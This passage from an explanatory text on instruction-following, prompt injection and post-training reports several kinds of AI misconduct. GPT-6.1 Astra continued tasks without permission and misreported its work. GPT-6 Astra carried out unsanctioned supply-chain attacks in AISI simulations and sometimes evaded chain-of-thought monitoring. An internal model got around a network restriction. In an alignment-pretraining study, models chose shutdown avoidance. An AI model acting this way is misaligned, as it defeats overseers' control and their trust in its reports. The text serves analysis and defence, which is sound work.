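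A model also seems to follow constraints better when its training signal measures them. Olmo 3's scores for precise instructions fell after DPO, whose preference pairs didn't test for constraints, and rose after reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

### Whose instruction counts

A company that builds a product on a language model usually puts its standing instructions in a system prompt, the message with the role "system" in the chat template. In the first section's example, the system prompt limits an assistant to the company's products, a customer asks for a poem, and a web page contains an instruction to forward the customer's address. The template labels the source of each instruction but doesn't specify which source takes priority.

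*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) proposes a ranking of instructions and a way to train models to follow it. The developer's system message ranks above the user's messages, which rank above text that tools return, such as web pages.

In some of the researchers' training examples, the instructions at different levels agree. To make these examples, a model splits a request into parts, which the researchers place at different levels. For example, "Summarise this report in German in five sentences" might become the system message "Answer in German" and the user message "Summarise this report in five sentences". The target is the answer to the original request, so the model being trained learns to combine instructions from both levels.

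In other examples, a lower-level message conflicts with a higher-level one. The target is the answer the model would have given if it had not seen the lower-level one. If a web page contains an instruction for the company's assistant to forward an address, the target answer deals with the customer's question and ignores the instruction.

A model trained only on examples of conflicting instructions could learn to ignore everything below the system prompt, including a customer's harmless request for a reply in French. After Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with fine-tuning and RLHF, it became much more resistant to attempts to override its instructions, including kinds that the training data had not covered, and scored only slightly lower on standard tests of ability.

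OpenAI's newer models score close to the maximum on the company's own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.99% on resisting users who tried to override a system or developer instruction. It scored 99.79% on resisting malicious instructions in third-party content, up from 96.23%.

These scores mostly cover familiar kinds of attack, because the attempts come from an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and OpenAI uses the same approach to train the model. The company was more careful when testing whether Astra refuses harmful requests, and generated half of those prompts with an attacker that had produced no training data.

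### One channel for instructions and data

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads for a task. It remains possible because a language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens. A database, by contrast, can receive a command and a customer's name separately, so that it never executes the name.

Role markers show where a web page begins and ends, and the software can stop the page from containing fake markers. But the words between the markers still enter the same computation as the instructions and can affect every later token. The model couldn't summarize the page otherwise. Training can teach the model to treat an instruction on the page as information, but this learned tendency is not guaranteed to hold.

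Even a small failure rate matters if an agent reads a lot of hostile text. If attacks were independent and the model resisted each with probability 0.9979, it would resist 100 in a row with probability 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81. At the earlier rate of 0.9623, that probability would be 0.02. Real attacks are not independent, because an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it. In its tests with attackers who adapt over a conversation, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a given budget.

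Developers can also limit the damage when training fails. For example, they can require the user's approval before an agent sends a message, or block its access to private files while it browses unfamiliar websites.

### Whether the behaviour lasts

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that further training on ordinary, harmless instructions made chat models refuse fewer harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) saw the same effect in newer models (*When Style Breaks Safety*). When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 instructions, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by 41.6 percentage points. The rise was only 4.8 points with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, though they made one pass through that dataset instead of two.

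*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a second paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), offers an explanation. It found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. Once an answer opens with a refusal, even a base model will probably continue the refusal.

This makes the behaviour easy to disturb. Suppose a tuned model opens with a refusal 98% of the time, and further training lowers this to 60%. Harmful answers then rise from 2% to 40%, although the KL divergence from the earlier model is only about 0.9 nats. Small shifts at every token of a long answer can add up to far more than that.

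Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed two remedies. Developers can add training examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal, so that safety no longer depends on the opening. They can also restrict how much the first tokens may change during later fine-tuning.

Xiao and colleagues investigated whether the style of the tuning data helps explain why models comply with harmful requests. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public tests and removed the wording that asked for a particular format, such as a list. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often when the request included this wording, although the format has nothing to do with the harm. The effect was not significantly related to a model's size or release date. For the OLMo models, whose tuning data are public, the formatting phrases associated with compliance were also more common in those data.

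They then tested this directly by training Llama on 1,000 harmless requests, rewritten to ask for lists, poems, or no particular style. Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose most when those requests used the same style as the training data. Mixing in requests without a particular style reduced the effect. The model had apparently learned to associate a style with harmless requests.

Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples in the same style as the rest of the training data. The table shows results for Llama after training on 10,000 requests in one of six styles. The last column shows the average increase in how often an automated judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on harmless requests in that style. The other columns show the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points.

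| Safety measure | Lists | Poems | Legal documents | Average of six styles | Gain on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +56.7 | +34.6 | +9.4 |
| Safety examples in mixed styles | −3.2 | +16.6 | +9.6 | +3.2 | +9.4 |
| Restricted changes to the first tokens | +0.5 | +0.6 | −6.5 | −1.0 | +6.6 |
| Safety examples in the matching style | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.6 | −10.7 | +8.9 |

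Restricting the first tokens preserved the refusals almost completely, which supports the account by Qi, Panda and colleagues, but the model learned less of the new style. Using matching examples avoided most of that loss. Their average change in harmful compliance, −10.7 points, is due in large part to Shakespearean English, where compliance fell by 34 points.

The advantage of matching examples was smaller on real datasets. With Dolly, they reduced harmful compliance by 4.5 points, compared with 3.7 for mixed examples. Either remedy also works only if whoever does the fine-tuning includes the safety examples, and someone who wants a model without refusals can leave them out.

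A company's own updates can also weaken its control over a model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of two models it released in November 2026. OpenAI had observed regressions in their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. The adjustment only partly worked, in thezvi's reading.

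### Moving a model off its defaults

Most users want to change smaller things, such as tone and layout. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes how OpenAI expects developers to do this. GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists and tables, and its guide supplies a prompt that asks for clear paragraphs instead. GPT-6.2 Astra writes more briefly by default, and developers can set its tone anywhere from professional colleague to conversational assistant.

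OpenAI also suggests that developers who switch to GPT-6.2 revisit instructions such as "be concise". An instruction that made a wordy model readable may make a brief model too terse. To steer a model, developers therefore need to know its defaults, which can change with every release.

This advice comes from a vendor, without measurements. The style experiments by Xiao and colleagues provide a rough measurement. Training Llama on legal-style answers raised its win rate on legal-style requests by 19.7 points, so merely asking for the style had left considerable room for improvement. For code, the gain was only 2.0 points. But GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the answers Llama's were compared with, and also judged the results, so Llama may have gained partly by imitating GPT-4o.

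There is less evidence on how well prompts can control the viewpoint a model expresses. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Think gave much less varied answers than its base model to questions on which people's values differ, but they measured only its default answers. A model whose default answers vary little might still argue any side when asked.

Developers also have to decide who may change which defaults. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more often for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits for users under 18. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a small, separately approved group. Such restrictions ease the tension between steerability and persistence, because a user can't get the looser behaviour just by insisting.

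Some kinds of steerability make a model harder to supervise. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, it sometimes succeeded. This adds to doubts about whether chains of thought are faithful.

### The three kinds of model compared

The evidence below comes from models of very different sizes and ages, so it supports only a rough comparison. The last column also includes models trained on preference comparisons without reinforcement learning.

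| Test | Prompted base model | Instruction-tuned model | After preference training or reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit constraints | Weak in an early, small model: GPT-2 wrote the requested word of a sentence in 2% of attempts | Good on familiar constraints: Olmo 3 scored 83.9% on IFEval and 37.0% on IFBench | Better when rewards include checks: Olmo 3.1 scored 93.8% and 68.1% |
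| Conflicting instructions | No trained ranking, and only the wording shows where an instruction came from | Role markers show the source, but the training data must teach the ranking | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on OpenAI's own test |
| Persistence | Weak: Llama-3-70B with URIAL fell from 7.71 in the first turn to 5.09 in the second | Depends on the data: LIMA stopped following instructions in 6 of 10 conversations, and 30 added examples largely fixed this | Better in conversation: Meta's tuned Llama-3-70B went from 8.96 to 8.51. Further training can still weaken refusals |
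| Steerability | High: with reversed labels in its examples, PaLM's accuracy fell to 31%, so it followed them | Lower for unusual conventions: no Flan-PaLM model fell meaningfully below chance | Tone responds to prompts: InstructGPT was far more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be |

The prompted base model's behaviour depends on what the context suggests. This makes the model easy to steer but hard to rely on, because every new message changes the context.

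### Obeying a request and staying within its limits

A model can do what someone asked and still take steps the person never authorised. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program authorises it to change that program, but probably not to log in with a colleague's password. The person may not have thought to forbid this, so a test that checks only whether the agent obeys explicit constraints could miss it.

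In September 2026, partly for this reason, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used external tools when doing so was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done.

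In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model had become better at finishing difficult work and, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

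The evidence on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a different result in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued even after being told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. In some runs, it reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

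AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The rates also depend on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs and succeeded in 97% and 21% of those attempts, they would have produced almost exactly these rates. Still, the stronger model carried out more unauthorised actions.

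These findings are compatible with a near-perfect score on the instruction hierarchy test, in which someone tries to override a higher-ranking instruction. In AISI's simulations, the model left the permitted scope without being asked, because doing so helped it pursue its task.

### Where the cause might lie

A reward for finishing tasks could produce the behaviour OpenAI saw in GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task that it can't complete with the access it has. In two attempts it uses a service the user hadn't authorised and finishes the job, and in six it stops and asks. If the reward depends only on completion, GRPO gives each unauthorised attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each proper one an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes stopping to ask less likely.

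A penalty for unauthorised steps helps only if it is large enough. If stopping to ask earns 0.3, finishing earns 1, and the grader detects an unauthorised step a quarter of the time, the penalty must exceed (1 − 0.3)/0.25 = 2.8 for stopping to have the higher expected reward. But if the penalty is large and the grader sometimes flags permitted steps as forbidden, the model will learn to give up early. That would fit the trade-off Jain described. Similarly, a grader that is given only the agent's summary may score it higher if it leaves out a failure.

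The public evidence doesn't establish that this happened. GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent and less careful about its scope at the same time, as such a reward would produce. But a more capable model also finds more ways around obstacles, so it could overstep more often even if its training rewarded restraint as much as before. Earlier training data or unclear instructions about its limits could also be the cause. OpenAI attributed GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from its pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so a regression could start in any of those places.

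To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train copies of the same checkpoint with different rewards and give each copy the same tasks and permissions. The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra rest largely on Jain's description. They include no test scores and don't explain how its training differed from GPT-6 Astra's. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

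OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In the passages that thezvi quotes, the company reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. One of GPT-6.1's faults was similar. The prompting guide advises developers to state which decisions need the user's input, and its sample prompts tell the model to check before doing anything irreversible.

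OpenAI also tightened controls outside the model after a separate incident on 20 September. Mint reports that an internal research model, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but training continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed only after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

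## Choosing between prompts, demonstrations and reinforcement learning

A developer can often get the same behaviour in several ways, and the cheapest is frequently good enough. Most developers now start from an assistant that another company has trained rather than a base model, but the procedure for choosing a method is much the same.

### A decision procedure

Before changing anything, the developer should collect a few hundred realistic requests and decide how to score the answers. The procedure stops as soon as the scores are good enough.

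1. Write a prompt with instructions, and add examples if they help. If errors come from missing information, supply documents or tools.
2. If the model still fails, sample perhaps 16 answers to each request. If good answers turn up now and then, the model has the ability and needs to become reliable. If none do, it probably needs demonstrations, or the developer needs a stronger model.
3. If people or a stronger model can write good answers at an acceptable price, fine-tune on those answers.
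4. If a program can check the answers, have the model write several and keep the ones that pass. The developer can show one to the user, fine-tune on them, or use the check as a reward in reinforcement learning.
5. If people can recognise a good answer but can't easily write one, collect comparisons and train with DPO or a reward model.

Sixteen failures in a row are not conclusive, because a model that gets a request right 10% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 19% of the time.

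| Method | What the developer supplies | Main cost | How to undo it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions and a few examples | Extra tokens with every query | Edit the text | Wording that works on one model may fail on the next |
| Demonstrations | Hundreds of good answers for a narrow task, up to millions for a general assistant | Writing and checking answers | Restore the old weights and lose everything the run taught | The model copies the style, errors and narrow wording of the examples |
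| Comparisons | At least a few thousand choices between answers | Labelling, and sampling if there is a reward model | Restore the old weights | Training rewards length, flattery or other habits |
| Automatic checks | Problems and a reliable checker | Sampling many answers during training | Restore the old weights | The model passes the check without doing the job |

### A worked case

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions from its policy handbook, cites the section behind each answer and declines all other requests. The numbers in this example are invented. The company takes 400 past requests, of which the handbook covers 300. For those 300, it wants at least 291 answers supported by their citations and at most 6 refusals. It also wants the assistant to decline at least 95 of the other 100.

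| Version | Supported answers (of 300) | Wrong refusals (of 300) | Correct refusals (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 264 | 3 | 80 |
| Better document search | 284 | 3 | 80 |
| New rule and three examples | 285 | 9 | 94 |
| Fine-tuned on 500 demonstrations | 292 | 4 | 97 |

With the short prompt, the assistant gives no supported answer to 36 requests that the handbook covers. In 20 of these cases, the search software retrieved the wrong section. Training the model wouldn't fix that, so the company repairs the search first. The assistant also answers 20 out-of-scope requests, 14 of them for tax advice. A new rule with three examples stops it from giving tax advice, but it now also turns away customers who ask about sales tax on a refund, which the handbook covers.

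The remaining errors are mostly borderline requests like these. It is hard to write a rule for them, but an employee can easily write the right answer to each one. At ten minutes each and $40 an hour, 500 demonstrations cost about $3,300. The company should enlarge its test set before spending this, because 94 correct refusals out of 100 has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the model could already meet the target.

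Shortening the prompt would not justify the expense, because a 2,000-token prompt costs $24 a month at 60,000 requests a month and $0.20 per million tokens.

Reinforcement learning is hard to justify here. A program can check that a cited section exists but not that it supports the answer, so the assistant could earn the reward by citing the same section every time. If the company had a grader it trusted, it would still have to decide what a refusal is worth. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. An assistant that is right with probability q earns more by answering than by refusing if

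q − c(1 − q) > 0, or q > c/(1 + c)

With c = 1, the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With c = 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. With c = 0, refusing never scores higher than answering, so training would teach the assistant to guess.

### Facts in the context or in the weights

The company should keep the handbook in the context even after fine-tuning. Policies change, and an assistant that learned an old refund period in training might go on quoting it. Models can also draw some conclusions more easily from text in their context than from text they trained on.

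Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its context or through fine-tuning. In one dataset, each sentence named a fictional celebrity and then described them, for example as the director of a particular film. The model was tested by giving it the description and having it pick the name. It was right almost every time with the whole dataset in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the same sentences. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the description after the name, but not of the name after the description.

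A larger dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects under nonsense names. For example, if gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, the model should conclude that gruds are rony. In-context learning still did better overall, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning alone now produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the dataset pointed to the same conclusion. Neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the training data.

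Fine-tuning worked considerably better when the researchers first had a model write rephrasings, reversals and inferences from the data, then trained on those as well. In many tests, this worked better than putting the original text in the context. A developer who has to put facts into the weights can therefore use some computation to generate such text before training.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, mostly with nonsense words. They also note that Mosbach and colleagues argued in 2023 that the two ways of learning are more similar than they seem. Their results concern facts, not conversational habits. For those habits, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better in follow-up questions, even with few examples. For the support assistant, these findings favour leaving the policies in the context and training only the habits of citing and declining.

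### Revising a prompt automatically

A developer who has a scoring program but no demonstrations might go straight to reinforcement learning. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, proposed using the program to improve the prompt instead. Their method works like this:

1. The software runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any text from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message.
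2. A language model reads these records and rewrites the prompt to address the failures.
3. The software runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the score has improved, it adds the prompt to a pool and scores it on a separate validation set.
4. The software draws the next prompt to revise from those that have the top score on at least one validation task. A prompt that leads on six tasks gets three times the chance of one that leads on two.
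5. When the budget runs out, the developer takes the prompt with the best average.

The fourth step keeps prompts that are mediocre on average but solve something the others don't. With this step, the average score on four tasks rose by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the software always revised the best prompt so far.

In one task, the model has to search for documents twice to answer a question. The original prompt only named the inputs and the output. The revised prompt explains that the second query should look for what the first search missed. For example, if the question is about a whole region and the first search found the population of a small parish, the model should search for the region next. With reinforcement learning, the model would have to learn the same lesson from many scores.

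The researchers compared the method with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, giving GRPO 24,000 rollouts, or scored attempts, per task:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
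| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

The revised prompts helped most where the model lacked information about what the task required. GRPO did better on AIME, where good instructions are unlikely to make up for weak mathematics, although its six-point lead is only about two problems out of 30.

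GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, which suggests that a better-tuned run might narrow the gap. The rollout counts also exclude calls to the model that rewrites the prompts. The experiment used two small models, so it doesn't establish that prompt revision beats reinforcement learning in general. But it does support trying prompt revision first, because prompt revision is cheaper and produces text that people can read.

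Prompts that the software had revised for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts revised on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Sclar and colleagues had found that good formatting transfers poorly between models. Instructions that explain the task may transfer better because they contain information any model can use.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, looking for harmless additions to the prompt that would lower the score. Adding a few irrelevant facts, including some about honey and the Nile, cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. Most of its answers then ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

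### Do demonstrations only teach memorisation?

When prompting isn't enough, a developer may be able to choose between demonstrations and reinforcement learning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task, using an 11-billion-weight Llama model that can also read images. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as the prompt explained. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

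Both methods continued from the same fine-tuned checkpoint with equal computation. These are the results under the new rules, as the percentage of card games solved or navigation steps taken correctly:

| Task | Starting checkpoint | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
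| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning also did better when only the images changed. Training with it on routes in New York raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while further fine-tuning lowered success from 16.7% to 11.1%.

Fine-tuning caused large losses, but the paper's title is broader than the evidence. Reinforcement learning improved scores on the card game by only three or four points, and it could not restore the performance of a checkpoint that had already trained too long on demonstrations.

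Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a simpler explanation for the failures, which is that the fine-tuned models were ignoring the instructions. The instructions had been identical in every training example, so they had never helped to predict the answer. The researchers repeated the card game and added Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Their models failed when the prompt renamed the moves from "up" and "down" to numbers. When the researchers kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the old names, success returned almost to its original level, which showed that the models could still solve the puzzles.

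To fix this, the researchers gave the moves new random names in each training example. They also tried demonstrations with a chain of thought. These are success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Answers, varied names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Reasoning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
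| Reasoning, varied names | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Varying the names fixed the problem with instructions, and including reasoning in the demonstrations helped with harder puzzles. But the demonstrations with reasoning came from a model that the researchers had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows that a model can learn a general skill from good demonstrations, but not that demonstrations make reinforcement learning unnecessary. In the hardest version of the card game, with five cards, reinforcement learning still did better for one of the two models.

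If all 500 demonstrations for the support assistant have the same system prompt, the model may learn to ignore it, and a later change to the list of permitted topics would then have little effect. The company could fix this with very little work by varying the list across demonstrations and adjusting the answers to match.

### Longer training and better data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many comparisons also stopped fine-tuning too early. They trained Qwen3-14B's base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by a stronger model, keeping only the solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics, but some of its other skills had barely changed or become worse. With more passes, most of those skills rose above the base model's level. Eight passes through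 2,500 examples also worked better than one pass through 20,000, with the same number of training steps.

The data mattered just as much. All the versions below trained for eight passes:

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning with correct answers | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
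| The same without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long reasoning about a number game | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on a simple number game improved the model's performance in science and programming, probably because the examples taught it to try an approach, check it and go back. Testing only the short human solutions would have wrongly suggested that fine-tuning harms performance on everything outside the training data. The 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or nothing from the long reasoning.

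Training on long reasoning made the models comply with harmful requests more often, and much more so than training on the same solutions without the reasoning. All the training examples were about mathematics. The researchers looked for passages in which a model justified complying, for instance because the request was educational. They found such passages in 67.3% of responses after training on reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% for the base model.

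Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. Fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, but they don't claim it has a general advantage, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to how the developer sets the rewards.

### Forgetting

The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when a developer wants to preserve what a model can already do. Lin, Sang and colleagues report that Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that fine-tuning on demonstrations caused more forgetting and moved the model further from its starting point than reinforcement learning did.

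A formula in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, helps explain this. Fine-tuning on a demonstration is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

r(x, y) = 1/π(y|x) if y is the demonstrated answer, and 0 otherwise

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model would write the answer itself. An answer it would write half the time has a reward of 2, and one it would write once in 1,000 attempts has a reward of 1,000. The large reward exactly makes up for the answer's rarity, so on average training pushes towards it at full strength. With an ordinary reward of 1, the push would be a thousand times weaker. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens answers the model already tends to give, while demonstrations can pull it a long way from them.

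In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on the same mathematics data, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately. Both methods raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score by about the same amount, from 40.0% to 69.2% with fine-tuning and 71.4% with reinforcement learning. On a test of common sense, its score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

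To see what had changed inside, the researchers trained a separate network to describe the internal states of the base and tuned models with one shared set of features. Each feature has a weight in each model, and the tuned model's share of the total shows where the feature belongs:

share = w_tuned / (w_base + w_tuned)

A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a share near 1 means training introduced it. Most features were near 0.5 with either method. Fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes throughout training. The researchers identified a small set of features that were more active when the model trained with reinforcement learning solved a problem and the base model didn't. Disabling them made that model worse on several kinds of task, and strengthening them in the base model made it better.

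These results may not contradict those of Ren and colleagues, who found that recovery depends on long training, good data and a capable model. Shi and colleagues used models with 4 and 7 billion weights. A developer who fine-tunes a small model on a narrow task should expect some forgetting and test for it.

### New ability or better reliability

If strengthening features that the base model already has can improve its answers, reinforcement learning may mainly make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this by giving a model k attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of this is

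pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve the easy problem and has about an 87% chance of solving the hard one, so it averages 93%, while the trained model averages 50%.

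In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given a few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them when given many. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) argued that the training had been too short. After longer training on more varied tasks, its model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt.

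A base model's high score over many attempts can also overstate its ability, because some attempts reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Reinforcement learning can only change the probabilities of answers that a model might already give, but practice on easier problems also affects its answers to harder ones, because the model uses the same weights for both. A solution that was once too unlikely to appear in practice can then become likely enough for training to reinforce.

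A developer's choice between reinforcement learning and demonstrations depends largely on whether the model already produces good answers often enough for training to reward them. If it doesn't, demonstrations can give it a starting point. Jiang and colleagues' ReLIFT method alternates between the two, using reinforcement learning for most problems and demonstrations for the hardest.

### Training without demonstrations

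DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known attempt to train a reasoning model without demonstrations. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding correct answers and adherence to a format. The model learned to reason at length, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, since the reward discouraged neither. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.

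Other base models can't start this way. When Chu and colleagues tried it with their Llama model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the software couldn't extract an answer to reward. Lin, Sang and colleagues fixed a similar problem with just ten steps of fine-tuning. The Olmo 3 models trained without demonstrations learned and kept most of the base model's variety, but they solved far fewer word problems than the fine-tuned ones.

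Some of the difference may come from the base models' pretraining data. Developers now often put instructions and worked solutions into the last part of pretraining, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3. A model trained on many such examples may not need a separate demonstration stage, because its developers have in effect moved that stage into pretraining.

### Pretraining on text about AI

Developers can also do part of the work on an assistant's values earlier, during pretraining. A base model's training data includes a lot of text about AI systems, much of it fiction or warnings about machines that deceive people, and the model may draw on this text when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and varying only the text about AI. For two versions,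 they added documents written by other models, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and acts either well or badly.

They then described situations to the models and offered two actions. One of these was misaligned but useful to the AI, such as avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, both for scenarios like those in the added documents and for others:

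| Pretraining text | Similar scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect lasted through fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt that called for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the version with added stories of aligned AI still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version.

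Developers can add the stories of aligned AI late in training. Adding them in a further billion tokens of training at the end gave 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model. Models with the added stories scored two to four points lower on average on tests of general ability.

After post-training, the version that had been trained on extra stories of misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary version, which is hard to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, so later training can target it more easily. But when they added such stories only late in training, the harm persisted.

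Choosing the better of two described actions is also much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools, and these models were too weak to be tested on such tasks. Their post-training data mostly covered misuse by people rather than the situations in the test, and did not include reinforcement learning. A company with more suitable data might find that the stories add less.
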